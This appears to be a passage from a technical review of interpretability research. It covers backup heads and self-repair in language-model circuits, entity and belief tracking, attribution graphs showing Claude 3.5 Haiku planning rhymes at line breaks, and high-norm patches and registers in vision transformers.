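Other evidence supports the general outline of the circuit. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced signals between heads on 256 of these prompts without patching. They split each attention score into 64 parts, kept the few that accounted for most of it, and looked for the earlier heads that wrote those parts. Limited to the most frequent connections, the trace contained 69% of the heads in the original circuit, and about half of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. The trace also showed many parallel routes. According to *Talking Heads* (2024), pairs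 of inhibition and mover heads appear in several other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence saying Mary had a good day before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

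The account is still incomplete. With every other head held at its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also doesn't explain what the model's feed-forward networks do, though they are necessary for this task.

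### Backup heads

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. Other heads changed their behaviour and raised the logit for "Mary" in place of the missing ones. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these as backup name movers. Before the removal, four had already behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured "John".

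McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads rather than to these backups. Once the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they don't lower the logit as much.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, about 11%. Removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Most scores calculated from the intact model can't identify the backups, because an idle head looks the same as an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head's effect grew once the name movers were gone. Given one random backup and one random other head, this score ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution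 score from the intact model.

This can make a position look less important than it is. Suppose an analyst tests whether the last word depends on information at "Mary" by disabling the three heads that usually read it. The answer hardly changes because other heads start reading the same position, so "Mary" seems not to matter. Attention knockout is a safer test because it also stops these backup heads from reading "Mary".

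A backup head that was idle when the model produced the original answer should get no credit for that answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also reports this kind of compensation for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete, so removing a head still had a small effect.

### Objects that change boxes

Unlike the sentences about Mary and John, the prompts in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) change information the model has already read. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence is "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." The prompt then asks what Box R contains and ends with "Answer:", so the model must produce "sock" at the colon.

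A model could update its representation of the boxes' contents as soon as it reads the swap, so that some state now links Box R to the sock. Or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when a question requires it.

Oh and Demberg patched hidden states in Gemma-2-9B on 300 examples, varying one box label or the object at a time. The labels "R" and "S" had little effect at their first mentions. Their effects appeared mainly after the swap sentence and passed through several intermediate positions on the way to the colon. The object's effect moved more directly, staying at "sock" until the later layers and then appearing at the colon. If the model had rewritten the boxes' contents, information about the sock should have passed through an updated state for Box R.

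They also compared two positions where the model might store an updated list of contents. Patching the colon had more effect than patching the full stop after the swap sentence, but this isn't strong evidence by itself because the model produces its answer at the colon. Better evidence is that patching the full stop affected only the box named in the question, while patching the colon affected the answer for all three boxes. The full stop seems to hold some information about the swap, but not a complete list. The model could still have spread such a list over several positions, which patching one full stop would miss.

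Tang, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with different models and different changes, such as putting objects into boxes and removing them. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's state at the last word of the prompt. Probes for whether an object was in the box asked about were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained on the state at the full stop after the last change did no better. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but these results and the patching results together make an early rewrite unlikely in these models.

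Models can make mistakes when they apply changes late. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object works like a tag that suppresses the object in every box. They used this finding to predict new kinds of errors, then confirmed them in the models' answers.

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find a circuit of 38 of Gemma's 672 heads. The circuit got 89% of held-out prompts right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size. One group of its heads seems to determine which position the model reads the answer from. Replacing only their attention weights at the colon with those from a prompt that pointed to the first object raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. With weights from a prompt that had different objects in the same arrangement, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26. This small increase is expected, because attention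 weights alone can't bring in a word that isn't in the prompt.

These heads find the object by matching. The query at the colon contains a marker for a box-object pair, and the keys at the original box and object contain the same marker. Shifting the query towards another pair's marker moved the heads' attention to that pair and changed the answer margin by 4.25. Shifting the keys as well brought the attention back, though the margin remained 1.57 higher, compared with 0.48 for a random shift. In two Llama models, changing the queries had little effect and the keys mattered more. All of these prompts used single-word objects and very few swaps, which is far simpler than following objects through a story.

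### Looking back in stories about beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a related mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

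The model appears to mark each character, container and drink as first or second in order of mention. At "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and her container alongside the marker for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model brings their markers to the final colon and uses them to find the matching markers at "coffee". There it gets the drink's marker, meaning "the second drink", and uses it to look back again and fetch the word. Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

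The best evidence comes from patching the colon. A second story had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", now the first drink in the text. Copying the colon's state from this story into the original run made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases from layer 56 on. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories.

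"Beer" was the first drink in the original story, so in those layers the colon held something like "the first drink", which the model applied to the story it was reading. An experimenter who checked only for "tea" would have seen no effect before layer 56 and might have concluded that the colon held nothing useful until then.

A further experiment shows that patching one place at a time can miss information. Adding a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" can change the answer about Bob's beliefs from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the states of that sentence produced the same change in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer positions produced it after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, only patching both places together produced it.

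Prakash and colleagues think that by then the model has put one copy of a marker at the sentence and another at the later positions, and that it must match the two. Changing only one copy breaks the match, so a search that patched the two places separately would find eight layers where the information seemed to be missing.

In both the belief stories and the box prompts, the model leaves the answer word at its original position and moves information about where to find it. Gemma has an additional step because the swap changes which place is right.

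### Copies and computed facts

Some of the signals in these circuits are copies of a word, while others are facts that the model computes from several words.

| Position | Information it holds | Copy or computed |
|---|---|---|
| "went" | The previous word was "John" | Copy |
| Second "John" | This name appeared before, after "and" | Computed |
| "to", last layers | "Mary" | Copy |
| Colon in the box prompt, before retrieval | Look where Box S's object was | Computed |
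| Colon in the box prompt, last layers | "sock" | Copy |
| "coffee" | Second character, second container | Computed from the order of mention |

A copied answer comes from a single word in the prompt, so a replacement method attributes the answer to the right word. For example, replacing "sock" with "cup" in the box prompt changes the answer to "cup".

A computed fact can't be traced to one word in the same way. The repetition of "John" disappears if only one "John" changes, but if both become "Mark", a name is still repeated and the right answer is still "Mary". Suppose the repetition adds 2 to the logit difference. Replacing the two occurrences one at a time would credit each with 2, or 4 in total, while replacing both with "Mark" would credit them with nothing. The experiment doesn't measure how to divide the credit, so an even split of 1 each would be a convention.

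Which words deserve credit also depends on the alternative answer the user has in mind. The word "Mary" explains why the model chose "Mary" over "Susan", a name that isn't in the sentence, while the two occurrences of "John" explain why it chose "Mary" over "John". Likewise, "sock" explains why Gemma didn't answer "cup", but the swap sentence and the "R" in the question explain why it didn't answer "rabbit".

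## A rhyme planned at the end of the previous line

When asked for a rhyming couplet that starts with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model appears to represent "rabbit" as a possible ending before it starts the second line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found features for the word at the line break, and changing them there changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. The line-break position therefore carries information about a word that isn't in the prompt.

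Researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in open models. Most of those models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead, but two of Google's Gemma models clearly use the line break.

### How an attribution graph is built

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps behind one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them. The name "attribution graph" also refers to a separate method for analysing written reasoning.

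The researchers begin with the feed-forward networks, whose neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward outputs using a large set of features, most of them inactive at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical position. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyme, and the researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them most.

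Let $h^{\ell}$ be the state that enters the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$. The transcoder computes the feature activations $z^{\ell}$ and the imitated output $\hat m^{\ell}$ as

$$z^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}h^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat m^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}z^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. A feature in one layer can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

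For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then build a local replacement model that uses the features in place of the feed-forward networks and adds fixed error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They keep the attention weights the original model computed on the prompt, much as Tigges and colleagues did when they patched commas. On the unedited prompt, the replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly. Because the attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so they can calculate it exactly.

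The graph has one node for each active feature at each position, as well as nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. Suppose a rhyme feature at "it" has an activation of 2, a head at the line break reads "it" with weight 0.9, and the rest of the route multiplies the signal by 0.5. The edge is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold.

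Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They group similar features by hand.

Each node in an attribution graph has both a position and a description of what the model represents there, which avoids the labelling mistake that a heatmap of hidden states can lead to. For example, the graph labels a "rabbit" feature at the line break with both its meaning and its position.

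### "Rabbit" and "habit" before the second line

Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "rabbit" and found that features for possible last words were active before Haiku wrote the second line. Features at "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", and these activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The candidate features supported features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing most of the line first and then combining sound and meaning to choose the last word.

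A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the finding on Haiku itself. Suppressing or inserting planned words and rhymes at the line break strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, at one position at a time. This had an effect only at the line break.

This is good evidence that the plan for a particular word acts at the line break. The suppression half of the test is less informative than it looks, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was little to suppress elsewhere. The test also doesn't show that only the line break carries the rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that the Haiku study didn't analyse the activations at the last word of the first line.

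The plan affected more than the last word. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break supported features for comparisons, which supported "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and had the model rewrite the second line. It ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," and originally continued with books stacked to the ceiling. With "green" inserted, the model wrote about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". With "rabbit" inserted, it wrote about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "delight", so the inserted plan overrode the rhyme. One of the published successes for "rabbit"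 ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature sometimes sets the meaning rather than the exact word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or Haiku may not always plan.

### Why a score over the visible words misses the plan

A reader would probably dismiss a high score on a line break as a quirk of formatting, because a line break has no meaning of its own. Many heatmaps would also have nothing visible to colour at that position. An attention map could show that a later position attends to the line break, but not that the line break holds "rabbit".

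A planned rhyme is harder to display than sentiment at a comma, because relabelling the position with an earlier word doesn't solve the problem. If a user asks why Haiku wrote "like", part of the answer is that it planned to end the line with "rabbit", but "rabbit" isn't among the tokens that an attribution method can score.

A replacement method could still correctly give "grab it" some credit for "like", since replacing it with a phrase that sounds different would usually change the planned rhyme. But the user would see only that a phrase about grabbing a carrot led to a comparison, and wouldn't see the planned word that connects them.

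### What the replacement model leaves out

The transcoder reproduces only part of the original computation. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer research model's transcoder without error terms, it predicted the same next token as the original model half the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model's. Error terms account for the missing computation in a graph, but nobody can interpret them, and they have no incoming edges to trace further back.

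A replacement model can also match the original model's output without computing it the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model with a known computation, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result. It also reports that the usual penalty on active features could encourage this.

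The chain from rhyme to "rabbit" to "like" might therefore be simpler or more complicated in Haiku than in the graph. The interventions are better evidence than the graph because they changed Haiku's own output. But the couplet is an example selected from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why a position was read

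Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain their values. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.9 contributes to the edge, but the graph doesn't show why it is 0.9. For the couplet, the graph shows information passing from the line break to later words, but not why the heads at those words attend to the line break. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described the question of why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem.

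Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed it by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. They used sparse autoencoders to write the states at the reading position $q$ and the position read $k$ as sums of feature vectors $v$ with activations $z$. Before the softmax, and leaving out constant scaling, the attention score is then

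$$\sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\,z_j^{k}\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term means that feature $i$ at the reading position and feature $j$ at the other position together attract attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

One of their examples shows how much a graph with fixed attention can miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both times, broadly similar features at "banana" gave strong input to the features behind the answer. The main difference was which heads carried the information. One group of heads reads "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. When "yellow" was replaced with "red" only in the input these heads used to decide where to attend, the answer changed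 from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains scores better than it explains the final weights. A position can get a large weight just because the others scored poorly, and researchers have to look for these cases by hand. Error terms also blocked some of the traces. Kamath and colleagues didn't apply the method to a poem, so it is unclear why Haiku attends to the line break. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which proposes another way to split attention scores, still describes a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

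*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a partial answer for another family of models, using feature graphs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. As the larger models approach the end of the second line, features for being near a line's end become active. Together with "end of line" features at the end of the first line, they make the model attend back to that position and bring the rhyme forward. The rhyme is therefore stored at the end of the first line, but the model mostly retrieves it near the end of the second.

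### The line break in open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average states for two rhymes and added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a similar result with activation patching. They replaced the states at one position with those from a prompt whose first line had a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line followed that rhyme. The table shows results for four of their 14 models, with all layers patched at once.

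| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Patching the last word then becomes much less effective, while patching the line break peaks at 63% at layer 33. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

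Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. At the line break, three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the last word, so their attention maps show the route clearly. But patching those three had almost no effect, and recovering most of the 63% required patching all five.

Probes alone would have been misleading. They could also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, although patching that position had almost no effect. A heatmap based on such a probe would highlight the line break, which these models barely use for the rhyme. The rhyme information comes from the last word of the line and stays mostly at that word's position, so labelling the state there with its own token would be correct in this case.

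Nobody has explained why Gemma-3-27B differs. Gemma gives the comma and the line break separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the line break. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger.

Even in Gemma3 27B, later positions can get the rhyme from the last word of the previous line as well as from the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from reading the last word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well with either one blocked, but not with both blocked. Blocking only the line break would therefore make it look unimportant.

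The evidence that a plan shapes the whole line is more mixed in open models than in Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 and got the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the words the models then wrote before the rhyme didn't make it any more likely than the original words did. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then asked each model to complete the rest. All their models, including Qwen, chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had been leading towards it.

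The two tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two sets of words, which could have hidden a small difference between the sets. Planning for one particular word, as Haiku did with "rabbit", also seems less developed in these models. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

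## Vision transformers: image-wide information in background patches

A vision transformer can store information about a whole photograph at the position of a blank patch of sky, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores a planned rhyme at a line break. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported this in DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. About 2.4% of its patches, mostly in plain background, had hidden states with far larger norms than the rest. These states held little information about their own part of the picture, but a classifier given just one of them could usually identify the type of aircraft in the picture.

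Attention maps of some vision transformers highlight empty background. Adding extra tokens called registers removes these bright spots, and later experiments have found part of what causes the spots. But a cleaner map isn't necessarily a more accurate guide to what the model used, and in the largest DINOv2 models it can be a poor one.

### High-norm patches in DINOv2

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and treats each one as a token. Most of these models also have a [CLS] token, whose final state represents the whole image. They are encoders, so every token can attend to every other. To see which parts of the image the model used, users often take the last layer's attention weights from [CLS] to the patches, average them over the heads and overlay them on the image as a heatmap.

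Attention maps from DINO often outline the main object, but those from its successor, DINOv2, have isolated bright spots in the background. Darcet and colleagues found that the hidden states of the patches at these spots had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most final hidden states had a norm below 100, while 2.37% had a norm above 150. They chose the 150 cutoff by hand, but the two groups were clearly separate.

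The high norms appeared around layer 15, and only after about a third of the training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had these norms. Most occurred at patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, so the model loses little by overwriting those patches. High norms were also more common near the edge of a picture than at its centre.

### What probes find in these patches

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches from the last layer, one to predict the patch's position in the image and others to classify the whole image. The table compares high-norm patches with ordinary ones and, for the classification tasks, with [CLS].

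| Property to predict | High-norm patch | Ordinary patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 22.8% | 41.7% | |
| Type of aircraft | 79.1% | 17.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 85.2% | 10.8% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class | 69.0% | 65.8% | 86.0% |

The position probe's predictions were off by an average of 5.1 patches for high-norm patches, compared with 0.8 for ordinary ones. Another probe was also worse at reconstructing the pixels of high-norm patches. So the states at these patches have lost much of their local information and contain a good deal about the whole image.

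The difference varies by task. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the high-norm patches were only three points better. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated that comparison on the same model and got 68% against 50%. Ordinary patches also contain some image-wide information. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten broad categories, a single ordinary patch was enough for 97% accuracy. Labelling a late state with its own patch is therefore risky even when the state's norm is normal.

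Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes support the storage claim, but they don't show that the model retrieves the information, and they don't explain the high norms.

If the proposal is right, it explains the bright spots in the attention maps. [CLS] gets a summary of the image by attending to a sky patch that holds one, so the map highlights the sky. That patch is the carrier, and the sources are the patches the summary came from, such as those showing the wings and tail of an aircraft. The colour scale usually runs up to the map's highest value, so a few extreme patches also make the aircraft appear almost dark.

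### Registers

Designers can give the model a place outside the picture to store image-wide information. Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input, each with a learned starting vector that is the same for every image. The model can read and write the registers in every layer and discards them at the end. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of model trained with and without registers: DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images; DeiT-III, which learns from class labels; and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. With registers, the high norms disappeared from the patches in all three. In DINOv2, they appeared in the registers instead.

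The image-wide information appears to have moved to the register as well. A probe identified the type of aircraft 73.3% of the time from a high-norm patch in a DINOv2 without registers, and 71.1% of the time from the register in a DINOv2 with one. The ordinary patches hardly changed, and a probe could identify their position with 66% accuracy in both models.

Cleaner patch states can help other software that uses them. LOST, an object-discovery method that needs no labels, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, adds patches similar to it, and draws a box around the result. The scores below give the percentage of images in which the box matched an object well enough.

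| Model | VOC 2007, no registers | VOC 2007, registers | COCO 20k, no registers | COCO 20k, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |

Even with registers, DINOv2 stayed below the 61.9 that LOST gets on VOC 2007 with the original DINO. OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers, probably because LOST used its value vectors, which had few background spots to remove. The spots were visible in its keys and queries but not in its values. An attention map of OpenCLIP may therefore exaggerate the importance of high-norm patches. Kobayashi and colleagues' length-weighted scores would partly correct this.

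Training with registers shows that the model will use a spare token if it has one. It doesn't show what causes the high norms, because retraining could have changed anything in the network. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches in masked autoencoders, which learn only to fill in hidden parts of an image and never have to summarise all of it. They suspect that training for a global summary causes the high norms.

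### A few neurons that set the norms

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found a more direct cause by editing trained models. In a small OpenCLIP model, high norms first appeared after the feed-forward network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at these patches. In the 24-layer DINOv2-L, they appeared at layer 17, and fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

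To test whether these "register neurons" cause the high norms, the researchers picked a patch, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had a high norm and drew attention from [CLS], while the original patches lost both. The researchers could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Editing the same number of random neurons didn't move the high norms, even with equally large activations. This is strong evidence that the register neurons determine where the high norms appear, but it doesn't explain why these neurons normally become active in plain background.

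Jiang and colleagues used the same edit to move the high norms out of the image patches. They added one extra token, set to zero at the input, and moved the activations there. This test-time register needs no training and removed the bright spots. In DINOv2-L, it raised the LOST score on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. In OpenCLIP, the score again barely changed (30.8 to 30.9).

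They also used the edit to hide part of an image from the model. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP imitates, often misclassifies an object when the name of another object is written on it. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time without the edit, but only 7.5% of the time when the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, about the same as when they painted over it. So turning a patch into a high-norm patch seems to stop the model from using what is there. This fits the finding from the probes that such patches have lost local information, and it is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model's answers.

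Another experiment casts doubt on whether the image-wide information in these patches is always useful. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered the small OpenCLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the model needs the high-norm states in some form. But Jiang and colleagues restored the full 71.3% by giving each attention head one fixed extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images. These vectors are the same for every image, so they can't carry information about the one being classified.

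So for this task, the model seems to need a constant position to attend to rather than a summary of the image. In a similar OpenCLIP model, Baxevanakis and colleagues' probes classified ImageNet pictures correctly from 69% of high-norm patches and 59% of ordinary ones. The high-norm patches therefore contained information about the image, but it was probably not necessary for this task. Larger models may differ, and the fixed vectors might do worse on a task that requires more detail than a class name.

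### Patches that read too much from [CLS]

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, asked where background patches get their image-wide information. They suspected that it comes from the [CLS] token, which collects it from the patches and which every patch can read.

They followed background patches in DINOv2-L that received more attention from [CLS] in the last layer than any object patch did. These patches first attended unusually strongly to [CLS] in layers 13 to 15, with a peak weight of 0.40. Their norms then rose sharply around layer 17, where Jiang and colleagues had found the register neurons. [CLS] began to attend unusually strongly to the patches only around layers 18 to 20.

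A simplified calculation shows how repeated reading could make a patch resemble [CLS]. Suppose that every patch reads [CLS] with a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in each layer, that attention copies states unchanged, that [CLS] keeps its direction and that there are no feed-forward networks. If $\rho_\ell$ is the largest distance between a patch and [CLS] after layer $\ell$, divided by the length of [CLS], then

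$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

With a weight of 0.4, the limit on this distance shrinks by a fifth in each layer, so after five layers it is about a third of its original value. The calculation doesn't explain why the norms become so large or why only some patches are affected.

Because the order of events doesn't prove causation, Ma and colleagues also capped the attention weight from patches to [CLS]. With a cap of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.4 drops to 0.1, and the patch's other weights grow by half so that they all still sum to one. A cap of zero is an attention knockout. They applied the cap in every layer of DINOv2-L and measured the same background patches each time.

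| Limit on reading [CLS] | Average norm of the affected patches | Share of [CLS] attention they receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that reading [CLS] contributes to the high norms. The high norms probably didn't just move to other patches, because the average norm of the remaining background also fell slightly, from 54 to 49. But even when the affected patches did not read [CLS] directly, their norms were still more than twice as high as those of ordinary patches, so something else must also contribute.

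Reading [CLS] may be the main cause of the high norms in one model and a minor cause in another. In the largest DINOv2, the knockout reduced the norm from 478 to 53, almost the same as for ordinary patches. In a large OpenCLIP model, it reduced the norm only from 109 to 89, while ordinary patches stayed at about 24.

This account is compatible with the findings on register neurons. A patch might absorb information from [CLS], which then activates the neurons that raise the patch's norm. Jiang and colleagues' edit could skip the first step because it activated the neurons directly. But neither set of experiments shows that information from [CLS] normally activates them.

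The new account also suggests different remedies. The simplest is to apply the knockout whenever the model runs. Ma and colleagues call a second method surgery. It uses 500 images to find a few directions in the value vectors that are typical of [CLS] and removes them from the patches. They also tried brief additional training that discourages a few patches from reading [CLS] much more than the rest do. The table gives scores on VOC 2007 for TokenCut, another method for finding objects without labels.

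| Remedy | DINOv2-L | Largest DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 52.4 |
| Knockout of [CLS] reading | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Additional training | 65.7 | not tested |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 |

The knockout helps DINOv2-L surprisingly little, given how much it lowers the norms. Ma and colleagues think this is because training has already built the problem into the weights. Another possibility is that high norms aren't the main reason TokenCut fails in that model. Training a model from the start without this route would help decide between these explanations, but they decided against it because of the cost.

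### Which models need registers

Baxevanakis and colleagues checked the original claims on more models and found that model size is a poor predictor of high-norm patches. Small OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models also had them, and one OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. The two smallest DINOv2 models had none. Registers still raised the smallest model's ImageNet accuracy from 81.2% to 81.7%, about as much as they raised the largest's (86.9% to 87.3%). The smallest model's gain can't have come from removing high norms, because it had none.

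They also stress that a bright spot in an attention map is not the same as a high norm. In DINOv2-L, attention maps had bright spots at patches whose final norm looked normal. The layer where they measured the norms may explain part of this mismatch. Jiang's and Ma's teams both note that the high norms in DINOv2-L drop sharply in the last layer, so they measured one layer earlier.

Swin and PVT, which process images at several resolutions and have no [CLS] token, gave different results. Their high-norm patches showed little or no preference for redundant areas. In PVT, classifying the image from these patches was less accurate than from ordinary ones (64% against 69%), but a probe identified their position every time. A high norm is therefore not a reliable sign of image-wide information in every architecture.

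For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the 2% of patches with the highest norms as outliers, a rule that selects patches even in models with no real outliers. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Removing a few features from the registers of the smallest DINOv2 changed the final patch states by 48%, while removing features from the supposed outliers of the version without registers changed them by 0.3%. This gap is not good evidence of a difference between registers and high-norm patches, because this model has no distinct group of high-norm patches. Removing the least active register features also changed the patch states almost as much (47%) as removing the most active ones, so the result is weak evidence about what the features represent.

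In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that the high norms are only a symptom. They scored each patch by how similar its final state is to [CLS] and checked how often the top patch was on the labelled object. The top patch was on the object in 68% of images for ResNet, a convolutional network, but in only 43% for a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the high norms but left the rate about the same, at 42%. The original DINO, which has no high norms, reached only 45%.

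Their explanation is that a label for the whole image doesn't indicate where the object is, and background usually covers most of the picture. The model can therefore do well by spreading information about the object into the background and collecting it from there. Restricting every layer of a small model to local attention raised the rate from 50% to 60%, which supports the idea that long-range attention contributes. But it also lowered accuracy from 72% to 64%, so the restriction removed something useful.

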